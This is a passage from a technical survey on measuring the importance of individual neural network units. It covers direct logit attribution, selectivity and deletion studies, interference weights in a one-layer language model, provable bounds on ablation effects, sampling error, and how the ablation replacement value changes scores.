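In a transformer, an MLP neuron's direct effect on the logits is close to the linear case. The neuron's contribution product is a vector, h·v, which is added to the residual stream. The model's final matrix, the unembedding, computes the logit of each token j as the dot product of the residual stream with a vector u_j. Ignoring normalisation, the neuron therefore adds h·(v·u_j) directly to the logit of token j. If h = 2 and v·u_j = 0.5, it adds 1. Reading off this number is called direct logit attribution.

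For a neuron in the last MLP block, only the final normalisation lies between its contribution and the logits, so the attribution is close to the deletion effect if the normalisation's scale stays about the same. A neuron in an earlier layer also supplies input to every later attention head and MLP block. Deleting it changes what they compute, and direct logit attribution leaves those changes out. An early neuron can have v·u_j = 0 for the right answer and still carry information that a later head needs to find that answer. The attribution can also overstate the deletion effect when indirect effects cancel most of the direct one, as Kramár and colleagues found for two neurons. Neurons further from the output have more indirect paths to it, so the attribution is generally least trustworthy early in the model.

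Even an exact attribution can be hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a transformer with one layer and no normalisation, so that each logit is an exact sum of contributions from three paths: the direct path from the current token and its position, attention, and the MLP. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model has to predict the token "E" after "IN". The direct path contributes most to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". The model correctly predicts "E" because it is the one continuation to which all three paths contribute fairly strongly, which someone who looked only at each path's largest contributions would miss.

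The three numbers are not deletion effects either, even in this small model. The attention output also feeds into the MLP, so removing it would change the MLP's contribution as well as attention's own.

### Selectivity against deletion

Contribution products at least take a unit's outgoing weights into account, whereas much research has looked only at when a unit is active. A recognisable preference doesn't guarantee that a unit is important, though this research assumed it did. Unit a has the same activations in the saturating network as in the threshold network, so any score based only on activations and labels is the same for both, although deleting the unit has different effects. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups tested how well such scores work in trained image classifiers. Those networks are now old and mostly small by today's standards, so the results are more useful as history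 than as a guide to current models.

Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity by comparing its average activation for the class that activates it most, μ_max, with its average over all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit whose activation averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

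They then deleted units one at a time by clamping them to zero (clamping to the mean did more damage) and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting change in test loss. In an MLP trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.095. Many highly selective units had almost no effect when deleted. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and they found no relationship in the later layers.

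Their other main result concerns whole networks. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed more and more units in random order. Accuracy on the training set fell faster in these networks than in networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on unmodified CIFAR-10, the five that generalised best also withstood removals better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varying training settings, robustness to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. A network's robustness to removal can therefore be a good indication of how well it generalises, even if a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to that unit's importance.

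Zhou and colleagues accepted the result about selectivity but objected to the measure of importance. They studied AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. No single deletion in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. But removing one unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%, and more than half the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10% when removed. Selective units mattered more when measured by the largest drop on any class, but less when measured by the overall drop, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

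Groups of units show the specialisation more clearly. Deleting the five most damaging units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40%, whereas deleting random sets of the same size had a negligible effect. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class each unit's removal would damage most. They fitted a simple classifier on three trained networks, using the classes or concepts each unit responded to, and it picked the right class for 38% to 39% of the units in two other networks. That is far better than chance with 365 classes, though most of the predictions were wrong.

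The L1 norm of a unit's incoming filter weights (the sum of their absolute values) predicted both the overall drop and the largest class drop. This is a little surprising, because in a plain ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises the norm tenfold without changing what the network computes. Presumably training leaves the units of one layer on similar enough scales for their norms to be comparable.

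Meyes and colleagues also looked at incoming weights, but examined how much they changed during training. For each of the 20 units in their digit network's first hidden layer, they used the Mann-Whitney test to compare the distribution of its 784 incoming weights before and after training. Deleting any of the four units whose distributions had not changed significantly did little harm. To check that this result was not specific to one network, they trained 20 more. Across the 400 first-hidden-layer units in these networks, bigger changes in the weight distribution generally went with larger drops in accuracy when the unit was deleted.

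The test requires a copy of the weights from before training, and it compares only the distributions of the weights. If training rearranged a unit's incoming weights among the pixels, the unit might detect something different, but the test would register no change. The score also leaves out the outgoing weights, so a unit that had learned a great deal but had no outgoing connections would still look important.

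Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that part of the disagreement about selectivity came from comparing units in different layers. They reduced each ReLU unit's activation to on or off and calculated its mutual information with the class, which is how much knowing the unit's state reduces uncertainty about the class. They also used a version of selectivity based on the class for which the unit's behaviour is most unusual. Then they deleted more and more units in order of these scores, averaging over 50 trained networks per setting on two datasets and 35 on the third.

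When all the units of a digit-recognising network were ranked together, deleting those with the least mutual information did more damage than deleting units at random. Within a single layer, however, units with more mutual information usually mattered more. To see how both can hold, suppose two first-layer units have 0.1 and 0.2 bits of information and deletion effects of 5 and 6 points, while two second-layer units have 0.5 and 0.6 bits and effects of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, more information goes with a larger effect, but across all four units it goes with a smaller one. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. In the trained networks, early units mostly carried general features with little information about any class, yet the later layers depended on them.

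The positive relationship within layers held for ReLU networks but was weak for networks with sigmoids or batch normalisation. The relationship can also fail in principle. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two binary units where the class is 1 exactly when one unit is on and the other is off. Each unit has zero mutual information with the class, but together they determine it completely. Conversely, two identical units both get a high score even though the network needs only one of them. Similar redundancy seems to have occurred in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, where they had to delete about 250 of the highest-scoring units to destroy the network's ability to classify, although 100 of those units were enough for full performance.

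A few years later, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, combined selectivity with the average size of a unit's activation. They studied four larger convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class and layer, they split the units into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each of those into four equal groups by activation. They deleted one of the resulting 16 groups at a time and counted how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

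In all four networks, deleting the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing it pushed the class "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. The effect was much smaller for some other classes, and for the junco, a bird, it did not exceed 60 places in any layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, deleting some of the other groups also did considerable damage.

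Hayne and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the class from a group's activations. The probes did well both on groups that were much more active for the class than for others and on groups that were much less active for it. Yet the network recognised the class just as well after the less active groups were deleted, so it evidently didn't depend on the information in those units.

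Activation size matters, as the contribution product would suggest, since clamping a unit to zero changes the next layer's sums more when the unit is very active. Part of the result may therefore reflect the size of the edit more than any special role of the units. Sorting the units by outgoing weights as well would have been a natural next step.

### Large weights that matter little

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic built their one-layer model to find out how far one can trust the weights themselves. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions. At most 256 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the token vectors must overlap. As a result, some tokens have strong connections that serve no purpose. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

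They multiplied out the model's matrices to examine each connection separately. For example, the dot product of one token's input vector with another token's unembedding vector gives the direct connection between them, called a virtual weight. They also replaced the 1,024 MLP neurons with a transcoder, a separately trained substitute whose 4,096 units, called features, are easier to interpret. The resulting model had about 331 million virtual weights, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original. Like the contribution products above, each virtual weight w adds s·w to its target, where s is the activation of its source.

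They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight that leads straight to the logit of token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½·w²·E[s²·p_j·(1 − p_j)],

where p_j is the probability the model gives to token j and E is an average over text. Take two weights whose source has s = 1. One has a size of 3 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.0001, while the other has a size of 1 and leads to a token with a probability of 0.3. Their effectiveness is about 0.00045 and 0.105, so the smaller weight is over 200 times as effective. A large push towards a token that other contributions have already ruled out changes almost nothing. Since w stays outside the average, one pass over the data is enough to score every weight of this kind.

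A linear estimate can fail for weights that lead to a feature, because the feature's activation function has a bend. A gradient would assign no effect to a weight that keeps a feature off, since a small change in the weight would leave the feature off. Turner and colleagues instead delete the weight's contribution from the feature's input and recompute the feature's activation exactly.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which makes it an ordinary deletion effect applied to one virtual weight. For weights that lead to a logit, it too has an exact formula. Removing the weight changes the loss on one token by

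log(1 − p_j·(1 − e^(−s·w))) + s·w if token j is the right answer,

and by the logarithm alone if it isn't. With p_j = 0.1 and s·w = 1, removal lowers the loss by 0.065 whenever j is wrong and raises it by 0.935 whenever j is right. If j is right 10% of the time, the weight's helpfulness is 0.035. The average is small compared with the individual changes and combines gains with losses, so even finding its sign takes a great deal of text. Turner and colleagues averaged over a billion tokens for the weights they sampled across the model.

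The clearest case of interference occurs in ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the logits leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from the same token. Sorting the weights by effectiveness drops "utions" from the top of the list and moves the "E" needed for ACETYLCHOLINE up to second place.

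The median weight from "IN" to the logits is about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness depends on w², so a threefold difference in size explains only about a ninefold difference in effectiveness. Nearly all the rest must come from how plausible the target tokens are when "IN" is present. So for this token, a typical weight is fairly large but has almost no effect.

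Whether a feature's largest weights are helpful varies from feature to feature. One feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights on the tokens that begin Chinese characters, and those weights are very helpful. Another, which responds to the ends of French words, has its largest weights on Arabic script, where they are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

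Large weights can also cancel. For a feature that becomes active on line breaks, the largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs add up to a roughly constant value, so position has little effect on when the feature is active. The effective weights include strong negative ones from other kinds of white space, which stop the feature from responding to spaces and tabs in the same context.

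Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of the virtual weights while adding only 0.01 to a loss of 3.38, and 85% while adding 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first increased the loss far more at every level. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness, but the most helpful 2.43% of the sample accounted for 90% of the total positive helpfulness. Harmful weights were common, but their total harm was only about a thirteenth of the total help, and the most effective weights were helpful.

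These figures describe single connections in a tiny model, and adding them up would not give a whole unit's importance, because the weights can interact. Turner and colleagues say that neither measure scales well to the largest models. Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but they calculated it for only a sample of weights because calculating it for every weight took too much computation, even with one layer.

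## What bounds hold on the effect of removing a unit?

A unit's activation and outgoing weights, together with some knowledge of the later layers, bound its deletion effect but don't determine it. Running the network without the unit gives the effect for only one input and one set of removed units, whereas a bound can cover untested inputs and more combinations of units than anyone could test. However, these bounds are often far above the true effect, and they usually get looser with each layer between the unit and the output.

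### A ceiling for one unit

Removing unit i shifts the next layer's sums by −h_i·w_i, where w_i is now the vector of all the unit's outgoing weights. The Lipschitz constant of the later layers, written Λ here, is the greatest factor by which they can amplify a change: if the sums move by a distance d, the output moves by at most Λ·d. The distance in this case is |h_i|·‖w_i‖, where ‖w_i‖ is the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Therefore

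|change in y| ≤ |h_i|·‖w_i‖·Λ.

If the replacement value is a constant c instead of zero, |h_i − c| takes the place of |h_i|.

In the threshold network, y = ReLU(a+b−1), unit a has an activation of 1 at x = 1 and a single outgoing weight of 1. The ReLU after it never amplifies a change, so removing a changes y by at most 1·1·1 = 1, which is also the true effect.

In the saturating network, y = ReLU(a+b) − ReLU(a+b−1), the same unit has two outgoing weights of 1, so ‖w‖ = √2. The later layers amplify a change most when one sum rises and the other falls. Raising the first sum by 1 and lowering the second by 1 is a move of length √2 that can change y by 2, so Λ = 2/√2 = √2. The bound is 1·√2·√2 = 2, but the true effect is 0, because deleting a lowers both sums equally and the resulting changes in y cancel. The bound is loose because the Lipschitz constant covers moves in every direction, including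 those that deleting a cannot produce.

The tenfold rescaling of the saturating network's first ReLU, which left the function unchanged, makes the bound worse still, raising it from 2 to 10.1. A version that treats each connection separately avoids this:

|change in y| ≤ |h_i|·Σ_k |w_ki|·Λ_k,

where Λ_k is the greatest amplification from the sum of unit k alone to the output. In the rescaled network this gives 10·0.1 + 1·1 = 2, as before. So knowing the later amplification cures the problem of arbitrary scales that spoiled the plain contribution product, although it doesn't cure the problem of cancellation.

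These upper bounds hold no matter which other units in the same layer have already been removed. The effect of removing several units from one layer is therefore at most the sum of their bounds. Each bound also applies to the unit's Shapley value within its layer, which is the unit's marginal effect averaged over all orders of adding the layer's units.

There is no matching lower bound. However large a unit's outgoing weights are, deleting it can have zero effect, because the unit may be silent, the receiving units may be switched off, or their changes may cancel. Knowing the unit's activation as well still doesn't guarantee a nonzero effect. In ReLU(1000a+1000b) − ReLU(1000a+1000b−1000), which is the saturating network with its output multiplied by 1,000, unit a has two outgoing weights of 1,000, but deleting it at x = 1 does not change the output.

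A positive lower bound exists only if the later layers are guaranteed to pass on some of the change. Suppose a unit with activation h feeds, through a weight w, a single leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 instead of 0 for negative sums. If the leaky ReLU connects to the output with a weight of 1, deleting the unit changes the output by at least 0.01·|h·w|. There is no such guarantee with an ordinary ReLU, or in a network with several paths whose effects can cancel.

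### From logits to loss

Many deletion scores measure a change in cross-entropy, and a bound on the logits gives one on this loss too. Write s_j for the logit of answer j and s_c for that of the correct answer. The loss is

log Σ_j exp(s_j) − s_c.

Suppose removing a unit changes no logit by more than δ. Then s_c changes by at most δ. The exponential of each logit changes by a factor between e^−δ and e^δ, so their sum does too, and the logarithm of the sum changes by at most δ. The loss is this logarithm minus s_c, so it changes by at most 2δ.

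The increase in loss comes close to this limit when the network is confidently wrong. If the correct answer has a logit of −10 and the only other answer has a logit of 0, the loss is about 10. Lowering the correct answer's logit by 1 and raising the other by 1 increases the loss by about 2, to about 12. The increase is further below the limit when the network is right. If the correct answer has a logit of 2 and the other has a logit of 0, the same changes increase the loss by 0.57, from 0.13 to 0.69.

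If removing a unit moves no logit by more than δ, the answer cannot change when the leading logit exceeds every other by more than 2δ. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use a rule that turns a probability into such a margin. If softmax gives an answer a probability of at least p, where p is at least one half, its logit leads every other by at least ln(p/(1−p)). For p = 0.9 the lead is at least 2.19, so a removal that moves no logit by more than 1.09 cannot change the answer.

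### How many units can fail at once

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived bounds of this kind because each neuron in neuromorphic hardware is a physical part of a chip that can break on its own, and a chip that is flying an aircraft cannot be stopped for retraining. A "crashed" neuron sends zero to the others, so a crash is the same as a zero ablation.

Their first theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. The network approximates a target function with an error of at most ε′, while the application can tolerate an error of ε. No activation exceeds 1, and w_m is the largest absolute weight from the hidden layer to the output. The network can then lose any set of N_fail units, provided that

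N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / w_m.

Each lost unit changes the output by at most w_m·1, so losing N_fail units raises the error from at most ε′ to at most ε′ + N_fail·w_m. If the network's error is at most 0.02, the largest allowed error is 0.1 and no outgoing weight exceeds 0.01, any eight units can be removed without exceeding the limit. The bound gives no guarantee for a network whose error is already at the limit.

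El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's claim that the bound is tight applies to the worst case. This requires an input on which the intact network is already wrong by almost ε′, every crashed unit has an activation near 1 and a weight of w_m, and all the errors are in the same direction. Their proof assumes that such an input exists, but a particular trained network may not have one. If one unit has a weight of 0.1 and the others have weights of 0.001, the formula treats every crashed unit as if its weight were 0.1. Adding up the N_fail largest weights instead gives a tighter bound with little extra computation.

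For deeper networks they follow the error from layer to layer. Let the network have L hidden layers with N_l units in layer l, of which f_l fail, and let w_m^(l) be the largest absolute weight into layer l, with layer L+1 as the output. K is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is its steepest slope, and C is the largest value that a failing unit can send. The output changes by at most the forward error propagation,

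Fep = C·Σ_l f_l·K^(L−l)·w_m^(L+1)·Π_(l′=l+1…L) (N_l′ − f_l′)·w_m^(l′).

The network tolerates the failures if Fep is at most ε − ε′. For crashes, C is the largest possible activation, so the theorem requires activations with a known maximum. A sigmoid has a maximum of 1, so C = 1, but a ReLU has no built-in maximum.

The product makes the formula weak in deep networks. A standard sigmoid has K = 1/4, so a unit's output changes by at most a quarter of the change in its summed input. Suppose each layer has 100 units and no weight is above 0.1. An error in one unit can then reach 100 units in the next layer, and each extra layer multiplies the bound by 100·(1/4)·0.1 = 2.5. The bound for a single crash is 0.1 in the last hidden layer, 0.25 one layer earlier, then 0.63, then 1.56. A bound of 1.56 is useless if the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1.

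The error would reach Fep only if all the weights on the way to the output were as large as the largest, their signs made every error add up, and every sigmoid were near its steepest point. Trained networks have weights of many sizes and both signs, so errors partly cancel. But Fep can be computed from just the weights, the layer sizes and the activation function, and it holds for every input and every choice of f_l units in each layer.

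### Average crashes instead of the worst

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, considered the worst case too pessimistic for many purposes, and testing was no alternative. A chip with 150 neurons can lose 50 of them in about 2×10^40 ways. They therefore bounded the expected error when the crashed units are a random set. For one hidden layer, the condition becomes

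N_fail ≤ (ε − ε′) / (C·w_av),

where w_av is the mean absolute outgoing weight. Suppose that one unit has an outgoing weight of 0.1, 99 others have weights of 0.01, and the network has 0.1 of accuracy to spare. The worst-case condition allows one crash, while the average-case condition allows nine. Of course, the average-case result doesn't protect against losing the one unit that matters, so it is no use for scoring that unit.

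The multilayer version replaces the largest weights in Fep with mean absolute weights. Its proof multiplies the averages of successive layers, which is valid only if large weights don't tend to lead to other large weights. When they do, the formula can underestimate the effect of removing a unit. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, every first-layer activation is 1, and the only nonzero weights after the first layer form a single path to the output, with a weight of 1 at each step. Removing a random first-layer unit changes the output by 1 half the time, so the expected change is 0.5. The mean weights are 1/4 into the second layer and 1/2 into the output, so the formula gives (1/2)·2·(1/4) = 0.25. The multilayer formula is therefore better treated as an estimate than as a guarantee.

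The formula gave reasonably good estimates in small tests. El Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with three layers of eight units and others with a single layer of 48. For the single-layer networks, they measured the effect of every possible loss of up to five units on 60,000 images, which took about 10^11 runs and two months. The average error stayed close to the theoretical value even in the least robust network. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, did much better than the formula predicted. For ReLU networks with random weights, the largest error over all inputs was typically about a hundred times the average, so a bound that covers every input will be very loose for typical ones.

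A later paper by El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, shows that the effect of failures varies less when importance is spread across many units. Suppose each of n inputs equals 1 and fails independently with a small probability p. If the output is the average of the inputs, it falls by p on average, with a variance of about p/n. If the output is just the first input, the expected fall is still p, but the variance is about p because the output depends on a single unit.

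The same paper proves that calculating the expected error exactly is NP-hard in general (no known method is fast on every network). Its approximation uses the first-order estimate −h_i·∂y/∂h_i. The expected change in the output is roughly p times the sum of the units' estimates, and the variance is roughly p times the sum of their squares. The remaining error is small if failures are rare (at most about one unit in a thousand), layers are wide, and neighbouring units compute similar functions. Under these conditions no unit has much effect by itself, which excludes most of the cases in which the first-order estimate was badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warn that the expansion fails for ReLU.

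### Bounds for a range of inputs

Much of the slack in a Lipschitz bound arises because the bound must hold for every possible input. A bound for a limited region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a few grey levels per pixel, can be much tighter. The simplest technique is interval arithmetic, which gives each input value a range and computes a range for every later quantity.

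One way to bound a deletion effect is to compute the output ranges of the intact and ablated networks separately and subtract them. The resulting bound can be much too loose, because this method ignores that both networks get the same input. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, give the example of 2.1x and 2x for x between −1 and 1. Subtracting the two ranges gives a difference anywhere from −4.1 to 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. The two general verification tools they tried lost so much precision this way that neither could prove that a network computes the same function as an identical copy of itself. One of them hit a time limit of several hours.

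ReluDiff instead pairs each unit with its counterpart in the other network and computes a range for their difference, layer by layer. It requires two networks with the same structure and different weights. An ablation meets this requirement because it changes only the removed unit's outgoing weights, so all differences before that point are zero.

In the saturating network, tracking the difference between the intact and ablated networks gives a tighter bound than bounding their outputs separately. When x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, separate bounds put the intact output between 0.2 and 1.8 and the output without a between 0.6 and 1.2. These ranges allow the output to fall by as much as 1.2 or rise by as much as 1 when a is deleted. To track the difference instead, we calculate how much each ReLU falls. The first falls by exactly a, because its sum stays positive. The second falls by between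 a − 0.2 and a, because its sum without a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so clipping at zero can reduce the fall by at most 0.2. Since y is the first ReLU minus the second, a cancels and y falls by between 0 and 0.2. This is the exact range of the true effect, whereas the Lipschitz ceiling for the same region is 2.4.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff by shortening the weights of 49 networks from 32 bits to 16 and trying to prove that the outputs stayed within a set distance of the original outputs. ReluDiff proved this in 745 of 842 cases, while neither of the two existing tools proved it in more than 413. The largest network had 4,096 hidden units. For this network, ReluDiff succeeded on all 100 test cases when only three pixels of an image could vary, but on only 22 when every pixel could vary by three grey levels. These success rates may not apply to removing a unit, because rounding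 changes each weight very slightly, whereas ablation sets some weights to zero.

*NeuroDiff* (2020) refines the approximations further. In its worked example, analysing the two networks separately bounds their difference between −21.83 and 21.12, and ReluDiff's method narrows this to between −3.11 and 2.56.

Teuber and colleagues replaced intervals with zonotopes, which record how several quantities depend on the same sources of uncertainty, so shared parts can cancel. On pruned networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, their tool was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies the same technique to robustness across a network's whole input space.

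Deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other throughout a region is coNP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues proved the same for deciding whether the two networks always give the same top answer. Tracking the difference between the networks didn't help with that second problem in practice, because a tiny difference in the logits can change the answer near a tie. It did help once they required agreement only where the original network was confident.

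Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) come closest to a certified ablation experiment in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for a circuit, a small set of units that can reproduce the network's behaviour after the experimenter sets all the others to zero. The search starts from the whole network and tries to remove one unit at a time, keeping each removal if the logits stay within a tolerance. Such searches usually check the tolerance on sampled inputs, but here a verifier receives the full network and the circuit side by side with a shared input, and has to prove that the tolerance holds for every input in a continuous neighbourhood.

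For a network that recognises digits, circuits from the sampling version averaged about 12.6 neurons, but only 19.2% of these circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. Certified circuits averaged about 15.8 neurons, and all of them stayed within it. Across four image datasets, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits did. The rest may have exceeded the tolerance only slightly. The search removes units until the next removal would break the tolerance, so the circuits end up close to the limit and a small disturbance can push them over it. Still, a small joint deletion effect on the tested inputs is evidently weak evidence about the effect on inputs right next to them.

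Certifying a digit circuit took about ten minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds for sampling, and certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

In work on provable pruning, *Data-Independent Neural Pruning via Coresets* (2019) selects a subset of a layer's neurons and gives them new outgoing weights, so that the smaller layer approximates the original for any future input. *Pruning Neural Networks via Coresets and Convex Geometry* (2022) describes the selection algorithm, which bounds how much each neuron could matter, samples neurons according to those bounds, and reweights the ones it keeps. Because the remaining neurons get new weights, the guarantee covers how well a smaller layer can approximate the original and doesn't bound the effect of deleting neurons alone.

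### Attention and normalisation

Transformers pose a further difficulty because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose an attention head with one-dimensional vectors has query t and reads from two positions, whose keys and values are r and −r. Softmax gives the positions weights proportional to e^(tr) and e^(−tr), so the output is r·tanh(tr), which has slope r² at t = 0. If r is 10, the head can amplify a small change in its query a hundredfold, and r can be arbitrarily large.

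Bounds therefore have to assume a limit on the size of the inputs, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) does. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) obtains a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the core attention operation when the queries, keys and values have a norm of at most 1. For larger vectors, the bound is the larger of 1 and ‖v‖·max(‖q‖, ‖k‖), where v, q and k are the value, query and key. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes replacements for dot-product attention that have finite constants, such as one that compares positions by distance. These replacements help people design new models, but they don't help an experimenter bound the effect of removing a unit from an existing one.

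Layer normalisation keeps the vectors that enter attention within a known size, which makes a finite bound possible. But it divides by the standard deviation of its input, so it strongly amplifies changes when that deviation is close to zero. A small constant ε in the division keeps this amplification finite, and *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) bounds the layer's Lipschitz constant by max|γ|/√ε, where γ is the vector of learned scales. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.00001, this bound is 316. If the residual stream had a standard deviation of 1, the layer would multiply changes by only about 1.

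Constants multiply when one function follows another and add when a network adds two outputs. A block that adds its output to the residual stream can therefore amplify a change by up to 1 + L, where L is the block's own constant. Even with L = 0.5, a stack of 24 blocks gives 1.5^24, or about 17,000. If each of 12 attention blocks has a constant of 316 because of its normalisation, the bound is about 10^30. *Exact Attention Sensitivity* cautions that its bounds don't establish a layer's actual sensitivity. For a unit deep inside a language model, a worst-case bound of this kind is finite but too large to be practically useful, so the effect of removing the unit realistically has to be measured.

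### Sampling error

A measured deletion score has an error of its own, because the test set is only a sample of the inputs that the network will meet. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error without any assumption about the network. If n independent measurements each lie in a range of width R, the probability that their average is off by t or more is at most

2·exp(−2·n·t²/R²).

When the score is a change in accuracy, each test item contributes −1 if the network newly gets it wrong, +1 if it newly gets it right, and 0 otherwise, so R = 2. Setting the probability to 5% gives t = √(2·ln(40)/n). With 10,000 test items, t is 0.027, so the experimenter knows the change in accuracy to within about 2.7 percentage points with 95% confidence.

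An experimenter who scores 1,000 units will probably pay most attention to the extreme scores, which are the most likely to be partly due to chance. All 1,000 intervals hold at once with 95% confidence if each is allowed a failure probability of 0.05/1,000. This changes ln(40) to ln(40,000) and widens the margin to about ±4.6 points, which is less than double the margin for a single unit. Narrowing the margin for a single unit to ±0.5 points would require about 295,000 items. Scores for single classes are the least precise, since a class with 100 test images has a margin of ±27 points.

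Hoeffding's inequality allows for the removal changing the result on every item, but most single deletions change only a few. Suppose accuracy on 10,000 items falls by 0.2 points, the overall drop when Zhou and colleagues removed their bed unit. If the network newly fails on 20 items and newly succeeds on none, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about ±0.09 points, so the drop is real. If it newly fails on 120 and newly succeeds on 100, the margin is about ±0.29 points, and the drop could easily be chance. A report should therefore give the number of items that changed in each direction as well as the two accuracies, because the accuracies alone don't distinguish these cases.

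Hoeffding's inequality requires a bounded range, but cross-entropy has no maximum, so the change in loss must be bounded another way. If removing the unit can never change a logit by more than δ, the change in loss lies between −2δ and 2δ, and 10,000 items give a margin of about ±0.054·δ. The items must also be independent. Ten thousand tokens from a handful of documents don't meet this condition because neighbouring tokens share a context, and the effective sample size may be closer to the number of documents.

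## How does the replacement value change the score?

The measured effect of deleting a hidden unit depends on which value replaces its activation, even when there are enough test items to measure the effect precisely. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2.5 on every input, and its only outgoing connection has a weight of 0.4 and leads to a linear output. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 2.5·0.4 = 1. Setting it to its mean has no effect, because the mean is also 2.5. Both results are correct, because the output depends on the 1 that the unit supplies, but the unit carries no information about the input and could be replaced by a bias of 1.

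### Four replacement values

- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to 0. It shows what happens when the unit is switched off completely, which is what someone who wants to trim the network needs to know.
- **Mean ablation** sets the activation to its average over a set of reference inputs. It shows what happens when the unit stays at its usual level but stops varying.
- **Resample ablation** uses the unit's activation on another input, drawn at random. It shows what happens when the unit responds to the wrong input.
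- **Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson (2024) proposed in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss. It shows how well the rest of the network could do, as it stands, if the unit had to be constant.

*Thinking Sparks! (2025)*, a study of attention heads, splits an activation into its mean over a reference set and its deviation from that mean. Zeroing removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation, so the two scores measure different kinds of importance.

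Suppose the unit's activation is 2 on half the inputs and 3 on the other half, with the same outgoing weight of 0.4. Zeroing lowers the output by 0.8 or 1.2, and mean ablation moves it up or down by 0.2. Resampling leaves the output unchanged half the time, when both inputs give the same activation, and otherwise moves it by 0.4. The average squared change is 1.04 for zeroing, 0.04 for mean ablation and 0.08 for resampling. When the output is linear in the activation, the resampling average is always twice the mean-ablation average, because the replacement varies as much as the value it replaces. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* places all these replacements on one scale, as different doses of the same intervention.

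### Lost information and disturbance

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablation does damage. The network loses the information that the neuron supplied, and the replacement value may disturb the later layers. The lost information should be the same whichever constant replaces the neuron's output, but the disturbance depends on how far that constant is from the neuron's usual values. An ablation score measures only the total damage from both.

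Li and Janson call the two effects deletion and spoofing. In their example, a classifier relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information were deleted, the best output would be a probability of 0.5 for each answer, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But if the component takes its value from the other input, which is spoofing, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Spoofing can also produce a combination of activations that the later layers can't process meaningfully because it never occurred in training.

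Researchers usually describe this as an off-distribution problem, meaning that ablation puts the network in a state unlike those it was trained on. Li and Janson think that description is too broad. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine any one neuron's activation, so almost every replacement creates a combination that the network has never produced. The new combination does no harm if the later layers respond to the new value as they would to the old one. In the two-input example, the damage occurs even though the replacement is a normal value.

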